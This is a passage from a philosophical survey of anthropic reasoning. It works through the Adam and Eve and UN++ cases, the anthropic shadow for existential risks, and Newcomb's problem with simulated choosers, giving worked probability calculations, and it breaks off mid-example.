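Bostrom denies that this gives a believer in SSA reason to accept magic. A falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it, and Adam's resolve may likewise be a sign, to Adam, that a deer will come. An outsider who is not in Adam's reference class, but knows every fact about the world that Adam knows, should still give the deer a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming. The two have different information because Adam also knows that he is one of the first two people.

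We can go further than the outsider and ask what would have happened if a real Adam had tried the scheme. On Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, we consider the world most like ours in its laws and its history up to that moment, except that Adam makes his resolution. In that world the deer are where they would have been anyway, and none comes. So we should say that Adam would have been disappointed, though he would have been reasonable to expect a deer. He can't reach this conclusion himself, because it depends on knowing that many people came after him, and he doesn't know that they will.

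The same distinction applies to UN++. We may have the power to set up such a government, and we may have reason to expect that the bursts won't happen if we do, but it doesn't follow that we have the power to prevent bursts. Bostrom adds that under SSA we should think it extremely unlikely that anyone will carry out the plan. If someone does, then either the bursts fail to happen against the odds, or we are among the very first of an enormous number of people.

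This is a good answer to the charge of magic, but it doesn't change EDT's advice. EDT uses only the conditional probability, and Bostrom accepts that SSA makes this as extreme as the serpent claimed. Adam could therefore starve while waiting for the deer, even if he doesn't believe in psychic powers. Bostrom finds these remaining results repugnant enough to look for a better theory than SSA with a universal reference class.

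### Does it matter whether the future is open?

In correspondence with Bostrom, Leslie objected to the serpent's argument. He held that reasoning by SSA works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined, and that Eve's is not. Bostrom disagrees, and says we can still ask what SSA would imply if we knew that the world was deterministic.

The story of Quantum Joe makes the clash with chance explicit. Joe is alone in the universe and builds a device that has an objective chance of 1 in 10 of showing a zero. Any other digit starts a machine that makes ten thousand clones of him. Under SSA the probability of a zero is

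0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 0.999.

Lewis's Principal Principle requires a person to match her credence to the known chance, unless she has information that the principle excludes, such as a report from the future. Bostrom argues that the principle also excludes Joe's knowledge of his place among all observers, so Joe can accept the principle and still expect a zero. This makes the two principles consistent, but it also means that a physicist who knows the correct theory and has not seen any of the result should be almost sure that the outcome the theory makes most likely will not occur.

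Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, instead uses a version of the Principal Principle to defuse the doomsday argument. This approach is attractive because it takes Joe's physics at face value. But an example from Schwarz suggests that chance can't be the whole answer. A device will destroy humanity if the Nth digit of some physical constant is even, and secure its survival for millions of years if the digit is odd. Nobody has been able to measure the digit, but it is already fixed, with no chance process still to come. Yet it seems just as unreasonable to conclude from our early birth ranks that the digit is almost certainly even.

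### A narrower reference class

In the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom responds to this problem by applying SSA to *observer-moments*, which are brief stretches of an observer's life. On this version, a person should treat her present observer-moment as a random draw from the observer-moments in its reference class. Different moments of the same life may then have different reference classes.

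He tests this on an incubator that makes one black-bearded man on tails, and a black-bearded and a white-bearded man on heads. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If all their moments belong to one class, a man who sees that his beard is black should lower his probability of heads to 1/3. If the moments at which someone knows he has a black beard form their own class, the probability stays at 1/2, because every member of that class sees a black beard however the coin landed. Adam and Eve can also leave their descendants out of their class, because the descendants know whether Eve had a child. The probability that the deer appears then returns to 1 in 10,000, and under both EDT and CDT Adam should go hunting.

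The reference class can't be too narrow. If it contained only moments that feel exactly like one's own, observations would stop being evidence in a large enough universe, as they do under Neal's method. The same problem arises in a smaller example with three men in separate rooms. On one theory, two have black beards and one has a white beard, and on a rival theory the numbers are reversed. A man with a black beard surely has some evidence for the first theory. If the class includes all three men, the probability of that theory rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but if it includes only the black-bearded men, the probability stays at 1/2.

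So the men with different beards must share a class in the three rooms, but not in the incubator. This may be because people belong in the same class if they apply the same rule to a question that is open for all of them, though Bostrom mentions this only as an idea to explore. In the incubator, a man who sees a white beard knows that the coin landed heads, whereas nobody in the three rooms knows which theory is true. But suppose the incubator has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a white-bearded man on tails as well. The white-bearded man is then very slightly unsure about the coin. If his doubt puts him in the black-bearded man's class, it lowers the black-bearded man's probability for heads from 1/2 to about 1/3.

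Someone who changes reference class when the lights come on can also lose money. In the dark, a man should think that if his beard is black, tails has probability 2/3. He therefore accepts as fair a bet that wins £2 on tails, loses £4 on heads, and is void if his beard is white. If he then sees that his beard is black, his probability for tails drops to 1/2, and he accepts as fair a £3 bet on heads at even odds. Together the two bets lose him £1 whichever way the coin landed. If his beard is white, he breaks even. Bostrom can say that the man need not update in the usual way, because he has lost the information that he is in the dark. That may excuse the change in his probabilities, but he still loses £1 if his beard is black. Adam can't lose money this way, because he was never in doubt about his rank.

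Bostrom expects that some freedom in choosing the reference class will remain, as it does in choosing a prior. In the book's final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, he uses this freedom to judge how strong anthropic arguments are. Sound scientific uses of SSA give the same answer for almost any reasonable class, while the doomsday argument works only if our class includes people in the distant future, who may have very different minds and concerns. He thinks the argument has more force against the prediction that there will be huge numbers of people much like us than against the prediction that humanity will survive in some form. So nobody has to accept the serpent's advice. But Bostrom also allows someone with a universal class to keep accepting it, and it is odd to leave this optional when 9,999 in 10,000 Adams who do so will get no deer.

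### How often the deer comes

That figure comes from rating policies. Imagine 10,000 separate worlds, each with its own Adam and Eve, who all make the resolve. On average one couple sees a deer, and the other 9,999 are soon on their way out of Eden. The ex ante value of the resolve is

0.0001 × 1 − 0.9999 × 1,000 ≈ −999.9.

The calculation uses the chance of a deer and the value of each outcome, but not Adam's birth rank. For UN++, the plan is worth −0.9 × 150 = −135, compared with −90 for leaving the population alone.

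Bostrom warns against judging SSA by such cases, because probabilistic reasoning always misleads some people in unusual positions, and nobody's position is more unusual than that of the first two humans. He compares a dungeon with ninety blue cells and ten red ones, in which every prisoner bets that their own cell is blue. Ten lose, but the rule serves the prisoners well as a group because the other ninety win. He concedes that the comparison with Adam is less simple, and it does seem to fail, because Adam's descendants win nothing by following his rule. They already know that no deer came.

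We could let everyone bet at birth, before anyone knows his rank, on "if I am one of the first two, the deer came". In 10,000 worlds, 20,000 people are among the first two, and on average only two of them win. We get the figure of 0.99999 only if we pick a world at random, then a person from that world, and discard the result unless the person is one of the first two. This procedure gives a world of two people as much weight as a world of two billion people.

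Generalised thirding gives Adam the right credence without requiring us to decide how to treat his descendants. He faces his choice once whether or not a deer is coming, so he should give the deer its ordinary chance of 1 in 10,000. SSA gives the same answer if its reference class includes only people who face the choice. The problem in these stories comes from counting billions of people who never face it.

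### Who should act as if doom were near?

Rating policies still requires a view about what makes an outcome good, and that view can lead someone to act like a believer in the doomsday argument. Armstrong applies anthropic decision theory (ADT) to a choice between two coupons. Event X, which has probability p, would ensure humanity's survival and bring the total population to Ω. Without X, the total stops at ω. Event Y also has probability p but is unrelated to survival. One coupon pays £1 if X happens, and the other pays £1 if Y happens.

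Someone who wants the greatest total welfare values both coupons at p pounds and doesn't mind which she gets. Someone who wants the highest average divides each pound by the number of people who ever live. For her the coupons are worth

X: p/Ω

Y: p × (p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω).

The Y coupon is worth more because it sometimes pays in a world with few people, where a pound raises the average more. If p is 1/2 and the two possible populations are 200 billion and 200 trillion, the Y coupon is worth 500.5 times as much as the X coupon.

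A selfish believer in the doomsday argument would reach the same ratio. She gives survival a probability of 1/1,001 and Y a probability of 1/2, and 1/2 divided by 1/1,001 is 500.5. The two ratios are equal for any p, Ω and ω. So we can't tell from the choice of coupon whether a person expects extinction or cares about averages.

We can tell the averager from the believer in doom by changing the prize. Suppose each coupon gives the same small benefit to every person who ever lives, however many there are. The averager now values the two coupons equally, because she thinks X and Y equally likely. The believer in doom still prefers Y by 500.5 to 1. The averager's earlier choice therefore came from how she values a pound in a crowded world, not from any special fear that the world would end.

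Armstrong says that psychologically selfish agents also behave as SSA would suggest, but he works through the example only for averagers. A selfish woman who already knows her place in history gets the same pound from either coupon. It is hard to see why she should prefer Y unless she still values outcomes as she would have before learning who she was.

Averagers may also be interested in UN++'s plan. They give the bursts a probability of 90%, but if the extra colonists live as well as everyone else, a fixed amount of harm lowers the average less in a population a thousand times as large. The parallel with SSA is weaker for Adam and Eve. If the two of them bore the whole cost of a child, averaging it over two billion people would make it negligible, and an averaging Eve could follow the serpent's advice while giving pregnancy a probability of 1/2. But in Bostrom's story the descendants are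 miserable and would pull the average down to their own level. An averaging Eve therefore has a strong reason to refrain, whereas SSA makes pregnancy just as improbable however badly the descendants' lives go.

Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. ADT was almost bound to reach this conclusion, because it takes the outsider's probability of extinction as an input and never revises it for anyone's birth rank. A believer in SSA can reply that she was asking what to expect, not which coupon to buy. But if she acts on her answer, she has to explain why the first couples in all those worlds should keep waiting for a deer that comes on one morning in 10,000.

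## Surviving repeated danger: what a clean record tells those who could not have seen a failure

Unlike Adam and Eve, later generations have a history to learn from, and a long run of safety is normally a reason to feel safer. But if a single failure would have killed everybody, anyone alive to look at the record would find it clean, so some researchers conclude that such a record is poor evidence of safety.

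Repeated Russian roulette is the simplest case. A player picks up a gun that fires either on 10 per cent of pulls or on 50 per cent. She gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, plays three independent rounds and survives. The chance of that was 0.9³ = 0.729 with the safer gun and 0.5³ = 0.125 with the other, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that she has the safer gun is

(1/2 × 0.729) / (1/2 × 0.729 + 1/2 × 0.125) = 0.729/0.854,

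or about 85 per cent. Someone might object that she was bound to find herself alive, because dead players find nothing. If she treats her survival as certain with either gun, she learns nothing from it and stays at 50 per cent.

### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, apply a similar thought to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. In their model, a catastrophe happens in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If there is no catastrophe, humanity certainly survives. Given that we exist, the probability that the catastrophe happened is therefore

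PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

They divide P by this figure to get an "overconfidence parameter", which Ćirković had introduced in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007):

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

Suppose a supervolcano has a 1/2 chance of erupting in each million years, and humanity has a 1/10 chance, Q, of surviving an eruption. Survivors should expect to find an eruption in only one period in eleven, so η, the ratio of 1/2 to 1/11, is 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues take this to mean that the true probability is 5.5 times the survivors' estimate. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit, and they conclude that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

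Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that nobody could have observed the opposite outcome. They accept Hut and Rees's other point, that colliders produce far fewer dangerous collisions than nature does, so colliders add little to the natural risk, whatever it is.

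### Where the 5.5 comes from

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but denies that it gives survivors a reason to correct their estimates. Survivors who already knew that the chance of an eruption was 1/2 should expect to find eruptions in about one period in eleven. But actual survivors know the frequency and want to infer the chance from it.

Suppose they find one eruption in eleven periods, and compare an eruption chance of 1/11 per period with one of 1/2. Surviving all eleven periods has a probability of about 0.39 if the chance is 1/11 and 0.0014 if it is 1/2, which favours 1/11 by about 281 to 1. Given that they survived, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of about 0.10 if the chance is 1/11 and 0.39 if it is 1/2, which favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to 1. Together, the two results favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. Counting one eruption in eleven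 periods and ignoring the danger of extinction gives the same 72 to 1.

The shadow argument uses the 3.9 but leaves out the 281. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, as when someone interprets a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

The second model in *Anthropic Shadow* supports this criticism. It has N possible disasters, each with a probability α of happening and a probability β of being lethal if it does. The probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is proportional to

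α^k (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k.

The last factor doesn't contain α, so if the priors for α and β are independent, as they are in the paper, observers should draw the same conclusion about α as they would if no disaster could kill them.

Thomas thinks the anthropic shadow seems plausible because of cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Catching only long fish is no evidence about short ones, because the net would have missed them. But if the angler knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, people's survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, even before they study the volcanic record.

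To show that the observer's own danger makes no difference, Thomas imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. They know the same facts about the Earth's past, including that Jack exists. Jill would have survived to learn of a fatal eruption and Jack wouldn't, but neither has learned of one. Jill should clearly believe that the chance of an eruption is close to the past frequency. Jack differs from her only in knowing "I am Jack" instead of "I am Jill", and nothing about volcanoes makes either more likely than the other, so he should believe the same.

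A commenter on *Anthropically Blind*, a post that argues against the anthropic shadow, describes a person who spends an hour in a box with a radioactive nucleus that will kill her when it decays. The nucleus has a half-life of one minute, so her chance of surviving is about one in 10¹⁸. If she survives, physicists outside would suspect that someone had forgotten to put the nucleus in, and it would be odd if she alone had no reason to suspect this.

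### Attempts to correct for the shadow

Thomas finds the same omission in two attempts to estimate risks without bias. In one, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used our species' 200,000 years of survival to estimate its annual risk of extinction from natural causes. That record supports a risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times as strongly as a risk of 7 in 100,000. But they worried that a species might need most of that time to be able to study its own past. If it needs all 200,000 years, and they take it as given that we reached that stage, the record supports both rates equally. Thomas replies that our reaching that stage is also evidence, and including it restores the factor of a million.

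In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) estimate the rate of cosmic disasters from the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, rather than from our survival. They argue that if such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early. They conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that the disasters happen less than once in a billion years. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the Earth's formation date is no evidence about disasters that strike single planets, because a planet that forms late is as likely to last until observers evolve as one that forms early.

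The method can work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy every planet nearby and prevent new ones from forming. But even there it gives a weaker result than survival since the Big Bang. At 95 per cent confidence, the method shows that the typical time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years, while survival gives at least 4.5 billion.

### Which assumptions leave survivors at 50 per cent

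Thomas's argument assumes that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Supporters of SSA may reject this, so their answer needs a separate calculation.

Suppose each round of roulette is an age in a planet's history. The risk that an age ends all life there is either 10 or 50 per cent, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. People appear only after the third age. If this planet has the only observers, SSA rules out the histories in which nobody exists. The remaining histories have weights of 1/2 × 0.729 and 1/2 × 0.125. Everyone in them finds that life survived three ages, so the safer hypothesis has a probability of 85 per cent.

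Suppose there are 1,000 such planets, all with the same risk. On average, 729 have people if the risk is 10 per cent and 125 if it is 50 per cent. On either hypothesis, people almost certainly exist somewhere, and all of them find that their planet has survived three ages. SSA therefore leaves the hypotheses at 50 per cent each, as the strong shadow claim requires. SIA favours the safer hypothesis because more planets would be inhabited if it were true, and again gives it 85 per cent.

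The probability of the safer hypothesis also depends on the reference class. If each planet has one generation before each of the three dangers and one after the last, and the class includes all four generations, the fourth makes up about 21 per cent of the class on the safer hypothesis and 7 per cent on the other. The safer hypothesis then has a probability of 76 per cent. If the class also includes a vast number of people like Jill, whom the danger can't harm, the probability returns to 85 per cent.

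| Probability of the safer hypothesis | One planet | Many planets with the same risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 85% | 85% |
| SSA, only people after the third danger | 85% | 50% |
| SSA, all four generations | 85% | 76% |
| SSA, with a vast number of outsiders | 85% | 85% |
| Survival treated as certain | 50% | 50% |

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* reasons from population shares in a similar way. In one example, a woman who has spent her life in a cell knows that she comes from Wales but doesn't know how many people live there or in the United States. If she initially considers every possible Welsh share of the combined population equally likely, taking her birthplace into account raises the probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4. A survivor who counts the outsiders can likewise treat her own position as evidence that survivors are a large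 share of everyone.

The 50 per cent answer under SSA also requires all the planets to have the same risk. If half have the lower risk and half the higher, about 85 per cent of the inhabited planets are the safer kind, and SSA gives that answer even with the narrowest reference class. Asteroid risks presumably vary from planet to planet. The risk of vacuum decay depends on the laws of physics rather than on the planet, so it is a better candidate for the anthropic shadow.

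None of the standard principles gives 50 per cent for a single planet. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, describes a rule that would. It first picks a time, then keeps the prior probabilities of the hypotheses among worlds where somebody is alive at that time. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses it.

Treating survival as certain also prevents a person from using her existence as evidence for anything else. Baxter (2026), in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, argues that if very few possible histories contain life, the existence of life supports theories on which many histories are real, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Baxter acknowledges that this works only if we don't take life's existence for granted from the start. Defenders of the shadow might welcome the conclusion, since the shadow requires many worlds under SSA, but they can't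 reach it this way while treating survival as certain.

### Should the survivors pay for a shelter?

The people on a single planet now face a fourth danger, with the same risk as before. Living through it is worth 100 to them. For a price c, they can build a shelter that removes the danger. The shelter gains them 10 − c if the risk is 10 per cent and 50 − c if it is 50 per cent. Compared with never building, the policy "build if we get this far" has an ex ante value of

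1/2 × 0.729 × (10 − c) + 1/2 × 0.125 × (50 − c) = 6.77 − 0.427c,

so it is worth following as long as c is below about 15.9. Histories that ended earlier add nothing, because nobody was left to build. The two gains have weights in the ratio 0.729 to 0.125, the same as the survivors' odds after ordinary updating. They put the risk of the fourth round at about 15.9 per cent and will pay up to that price.

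Those who stay at 50 per cent put the risk at 30 per cent and will pay up to 30 for the shelter. If it costs 20, they build it, and their policy has an ex ante value of −1.77.

With 1,000 planets and gains added up across them, the weights are the same and the limit is still 15.9. It changes if only the average gain per inhabited planet counts. On average 729 planets build if the risk is low and 125 if it is high, but an average ignores this difference, and the policy is worth

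1/2 × (10 − c) + 1/2 × (50 − c) = 30 − c.

If the planets build at a price of 20, each of 729 planets loses 10 if the risk is low, and each of 125 gains 30 if it is high. Building raises the expected average by 10 but lowers the expected total by 1,770, so averagers should build. Their choice looks like a belief in the shadow, but it comes from their values. As with the incubator's tickets, including enough unaffected outsiders in the average moves their price limit back towards the adders' figure. On a single planet, averaging makes no difference if we count a dead planet as gaining nothing.

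### Information that arrives too late

*Anthropically Blind* argues that a sound rule of reasoning should not depend on how we describe a game. We can redescribe any deadly game so that a player who dies stays in it as a ghost who can do nothing and whose utility never changes. Every policy keeps the same value, but the game no longer contains a death. One reader objected that a ghost might still enjoy or suffer its condition. The post's author replied that, by definition, a player becomes a ghost only when their experience ends.

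The same reader proposed two rounds of roulette, with a prize for surviving both and a smaller one for stopping after the first. In the reader's view, surviving the first round shows only that the gun doesn't always fire, and anything more informative comes too late to use. But the first round can tell the player more than that while she can still use it. Suppose the gun is again equally likely to fire on 10 or 50 per cent of pulls, the full prize is 100 and stopping after one round pays 73. After surviving once, a player who updates in the ordinary way puts her chance of surviving the next round at about 76 per cent and continues. A player who learns nothing puts it at 70 per cent and stops. Before the game, planning to continue has an expected value of 53, compared with 51.1 for planning to stop after one round.

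### The Cold War

*Datasets that change the odds you exist* discusses whether decades without nuclear war should reassure us. Suppose the Cuban missile crisis had a 25 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, and an equally serious crisis has a 4 per cent chance of happening in any year. The annual risk is then 1 per cent, and the chance of getting through 62 years without nuclear war is about 54 per cent. With an annual risk of 0.1 per cent, it would be about 94 per cent. Someone who began by thinking these two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 64 per cent, so the clean record is only modest evidence that the risk is low.

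A clean record is much stronger evidence against very high risks than against lower ones. Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* compares a 99 per cent chance that the Cold War would cause extinction with a 10 per cent chance. In a model with a single world, a billion people live before the Cold War and another billion live after it if humanity survives. For someone born afterwards, both SSA and SIA favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because every world still possible for her has the same population.

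A nuclear war, unlike total extinction, would also probably leave survivors who could observe that it had happened. Taylor reports Michael Vassar's point that if such wars were very likely, we should expect to be living after one and to find traces of it.

Near misses are more worrying. A commenter in the discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes someone called Julia, who would have given many of them about a 25 per cent chance of leading to war, but noticed that the risk accumulates. If each incident carried that chance, the probability of getting through ten without war would be less than 6 per cent, which is a reason to doubt the 25 per cent estimate.

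But a clean record can also coexist with serious danger. A commenter on *Anthropically Blind* imagines several coins that kill the player only if they all land on 1 together. Each coin either always lands on 0 or is fair. If there are two coins and each has landed on 1 at some point, but never both at once, the player knows that both are fair and that the next toss has a 1/4 chance of killing her. The post's author agreed, but pointed out that if two 1s won her a diamond instead, she should also expect a 1/4 chance of winning on the next toss after the same record.

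## Newcomb's problem: an agent who may be the predictor's simulation

In Newcomb's problem, somebody has predicted a person's choice before she makes it, and one way to do this is to run a simulation of her and watch what it does. Otherwise the problem looks like an ordinary decision that one person makes once.

A woman sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor examined her earlier. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all this, and knows the predictor is usually right. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of the problem in 1969.

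Suppose the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever she chooses. EDT then gives

one-box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

two-box: 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000

and recommends one-boxing, as it does whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Under CDT she gives the box some fixed probability q of being full, since she can't change its contents now. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. The friend would want her to take both, whatever was inside.

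The ex ante value favours one-boxing, but this depends on how we calculate it. Cooper and colleagues condition on the woman's policy, as EDT does. Suppose instead that she follows CDT, and that the predictor worked from her DNA at birth. If she could bind herself to a choice at twenty, she would still choose two-boxing, because it would be too late to influence the prediction.

### Which woman is choosing?

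In the 2006 paper that introduced full non-indexical conditioning, Neal asked how anyone could predict such a choice so well. Almost any memory might affect a hard decision, so to be nearly always right, the predictor would have to measure the woman's brain in detail and simulate her thinking. If functionalists are right that a mind depends only on how its parts function, this simulation is a conscious being who also seems to see two boxes, and the woman can't tell whether she is that being. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had independently described the same idea on his blog in November 2005.

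The simulated woman's choice does have an effect on the opaque box, because it determines whether the predictor fills it. Suppose both women want the real one to have as much money as possible. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real. If she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, one-boxing is better under CDT by

1/2 × 1,000,000 − 1/2 × 1,000 = $499,500.

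She influences either the prediction or the real choice, and she doesn't know which, so she doesn't have to believe that a choice can change the past. Nozick's friend also no longer helps the case for two-boxing. Neal points out that the friend may not exist if the woman is a simulation, and that a friend who understood the situation would tell her to one-box.

Before the game, the policy of one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, a difference of $999,000. This is twice $499,500 because the woman's policy operates twice, once in the simulation and once in front of the real boxes.

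### A predictor that is right three times in four

The probability that she is a simulation is harder to determine if the predictor doesn't always run one. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor first tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates her and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. Its prediction is therefore right with probability 0.75. The ex ante value is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

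The structure is that of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one decision point on heads and two on tails.

| Decision point | Halfer's credence | Thirder's credence | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, real | 1/2 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |
| Tails, simulated | 1/4 | 1/3 | +$1,000,000 |
| Tails, real | 1/4 | 1/3 | −$1,000 |

Under CDT, one-boxing is better for the thirder by

1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 = $332,666.67,

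and for the halfer by

1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 1,000 = $249,250.

There are 1.5 decision points on average. Multiplying the thirder's figure by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is the difference between the two ex ante values, as the theorem behind generalised thirding implies. Multiplying the halfer's figure by 1.5 gives $373,875, which does not equal that difference.

Both still one-box, so the halfer loses no money from the mismatch here. But suppose the transparent box contains $400,000. One-boxing is still the better policy, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. The thirder expects one-boxing to yield about $66,667 more than two-boxing (1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 400,000) and takes one box. The halfer expects it to yield $50,000 less (1/4 × 1,000,000 − 3/4 × 400,000) and takes both, which loses her $100,000 on average.

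Her choice also depends on how the predictor makes mistakes. Suppose it always runs a simulation, but a careless assistant reverses the result a quarter of the time. The predictor is again right with probability 0.75, and the ex ante values are the same. Now there are always two decision points, so halfers and thirders agree that each has probability 1/2. One-boxing in the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4, which is worth $500,000. With $400,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is better by 1/2 × 500,000 − 1/2 × 400,000 = $50,000, so the halfer takes one box. It is odd that her choice depends on whether a coin or an assistant causes the errors when the odds are the same. As with Beauty's ticket, she could avoid this problem by following EDT.

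### Several simulations at once

A predictor that can't simulate people perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out what happens with three. Suppose the woman one-boxes with probability p, and each simulation randomises independently in the same way. The predictor fills the box with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

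She has a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. In that case her choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). One-boxing is therefore better under CDT by

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000.

This is zero at p = 0.99983, the policy with the highest ex ante value. That policy is worth about eight cents more than always one-boxing. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the real woman and her simulations can make different choices. A single simulation that two-boxes doesn't change the majority, and the real woman gains $1,000 whenever she two-boxes in front of a full box.

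If a woman is sure that she and her simulations always two-box, p in the formula is zero. No single simulation can then change the majority, so one-boxing has an expected loss of $250. CDT therefore permits her to keep two-boxing, and she leaves with $1,000. With only one simulation, CDT recommended one-boxing whatever she expected to do. With three, she faces the same coordination problem that kept the absent-minded driver in bad policies.

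In discussing another game, Neal suggests choosing the stable policy with the highest expected utility. That would solve her problem here, but she would have to compare whole policies, which CDT was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Which predictors can we treat as simulations?

Cooper and colleagues want to know how far the idea extends. They call anything whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy a *dependant*. A *dependence function* F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might have. For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For the predictor that is right three times in four, the probability of a full box is

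F(p) = 1/4 + p/2.

They then ask when some number of independent simulations, together with a rule for turning the simulated actions into a response, would reproduce F exactly. If such simulations and a rule exist, generalised thirding applies to the simulations, and CDT permits every policy with the highest ex ante value. The details of the simulations don't affect which policies CDT permits. For example, we could add another simulation and ignore its result, and CDT would permit the same policies.

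An exact match is possible if and only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that we can write without negative coefficients. When there are only two actions, this means that F is always 0, always 1, or a polynomial that lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test. It describes a predictor that is certain to fill the box if the woman one-boxes exactly half the time, and certain to leave it empty if she always makes the same choice. Suppose the predictor ran N simulations. If all of them two-boxed, it would have to leave the box empty, as it does for someone who always two-boxes. But if the woman one-boxes half the time, all N simulations will two-box with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the predictor could not be certain to fill the box for her.

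Approximations can cover more cases. If F is continuous, a predictor can estimate p from many simulations and apply F to the estimate. As the number of simulations grows, the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the real one. This gives CDT only limited support, because Cooper and colleagues show that adding tiny wiggles to the approximations can make CDT permit policies close to almost any we like. The best policies differ from the others in that CDT permits policies approaching them however we choose the approximations.

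### Generalised generalised thirding

Cooper and colleagues also propose a theory of self-locating belief that doesn't need simulations, which they call *generalised generalised thirding* (GGT). It uses only how a dependant responds to small changes in the agent's policy. Suppose the agent shifts her policy a small step ε towards always taking action a. GGT describes the response as

F(new policy) ≈ F + ερ(τ(a) − F).

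Here τ(a) is a policy towards which the dependant moves, and the weight ρ is how fast it moves. The agent's credence in being at a decision point is proportional to the dependant's weight there times the average number of visits to that point. She then reasons by CDT as if taking a at that point would make the dependant follow τ(a). An exact copy has ρ = 1 and takes a, so for exact copies the theory reduces to generalised thirding.

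For the 75 per cent predictor, we can give the predictor and the real woman a weight of 1 each. Each decision then has credence 1/2, and one-boxing at the predictor's decision raises the chance of a full box from 1/4 to 3/4. With the original $1,000 in the transparent box, one-boxing is better by $249,500. Multiplying this by the total weight of 2 gives the ex ante difference of $499,000.

The theory can also handle dependence functions that no finite number of simulations would reproduce. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face the prisoners' choice, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 2 each if both defect, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. Theodora wakes twice, forgets the first waking, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea has taken a medicine that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2. If she would cooperate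 with probability p without it, she actually does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She believes that Theodora will cooperate at both wakings with this same overall probability, so at each waking Theodora cooperates with probability

√(0.8p + 0.1).

Dorothea can use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for each of Theodora's wakings. Her credence in being herself is then 0.8/4.8, or 1/6. Cooperating costs her 2 if she is herself. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, it raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 to Dorothea. Cooperating is therefore better by

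5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

The ex ante value is 2.1 + 0.8p, so she should always cooperate, and CDT gives the same result. The slope of the ex ante value, 0.8, is 1/6 of the total weight, 4.8.

Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the dependence functions are differentiable (have a definite slope everywhere), CDT with GGT permits exactly those policies that no small change would improve to first order. These always include the best policies but may also include bad ones.

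It is less clear that the credences are beliefs about where the agent is, because the weights aren't unique. If the woman facing the 75 per cent predictor expects to one-box, she may give the predictor a weight of 2/3 instead of 1. Her credence in being at its decision is then 2/5, and she must suppose that two-boxing there would certainly leave the box empty. One-boxing is now better by $299,400, and multiplying by the total weight of 5/3 gives $499,000 again. The advice is the same, but her credence in being inside the predictor is 1/2 or 2/5, depending on an arbitrary choice of weight.

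### Where no self-locating belief helps

The method fails if a small change in the probability of an action can make the payoff jump. Suppose a woman can go left or right. Going left pays $100. If she goes right, a host opens a file that records how likely she was to go right. The host pays her $1,000 if that probability was zero, and nothing if it was any higher.

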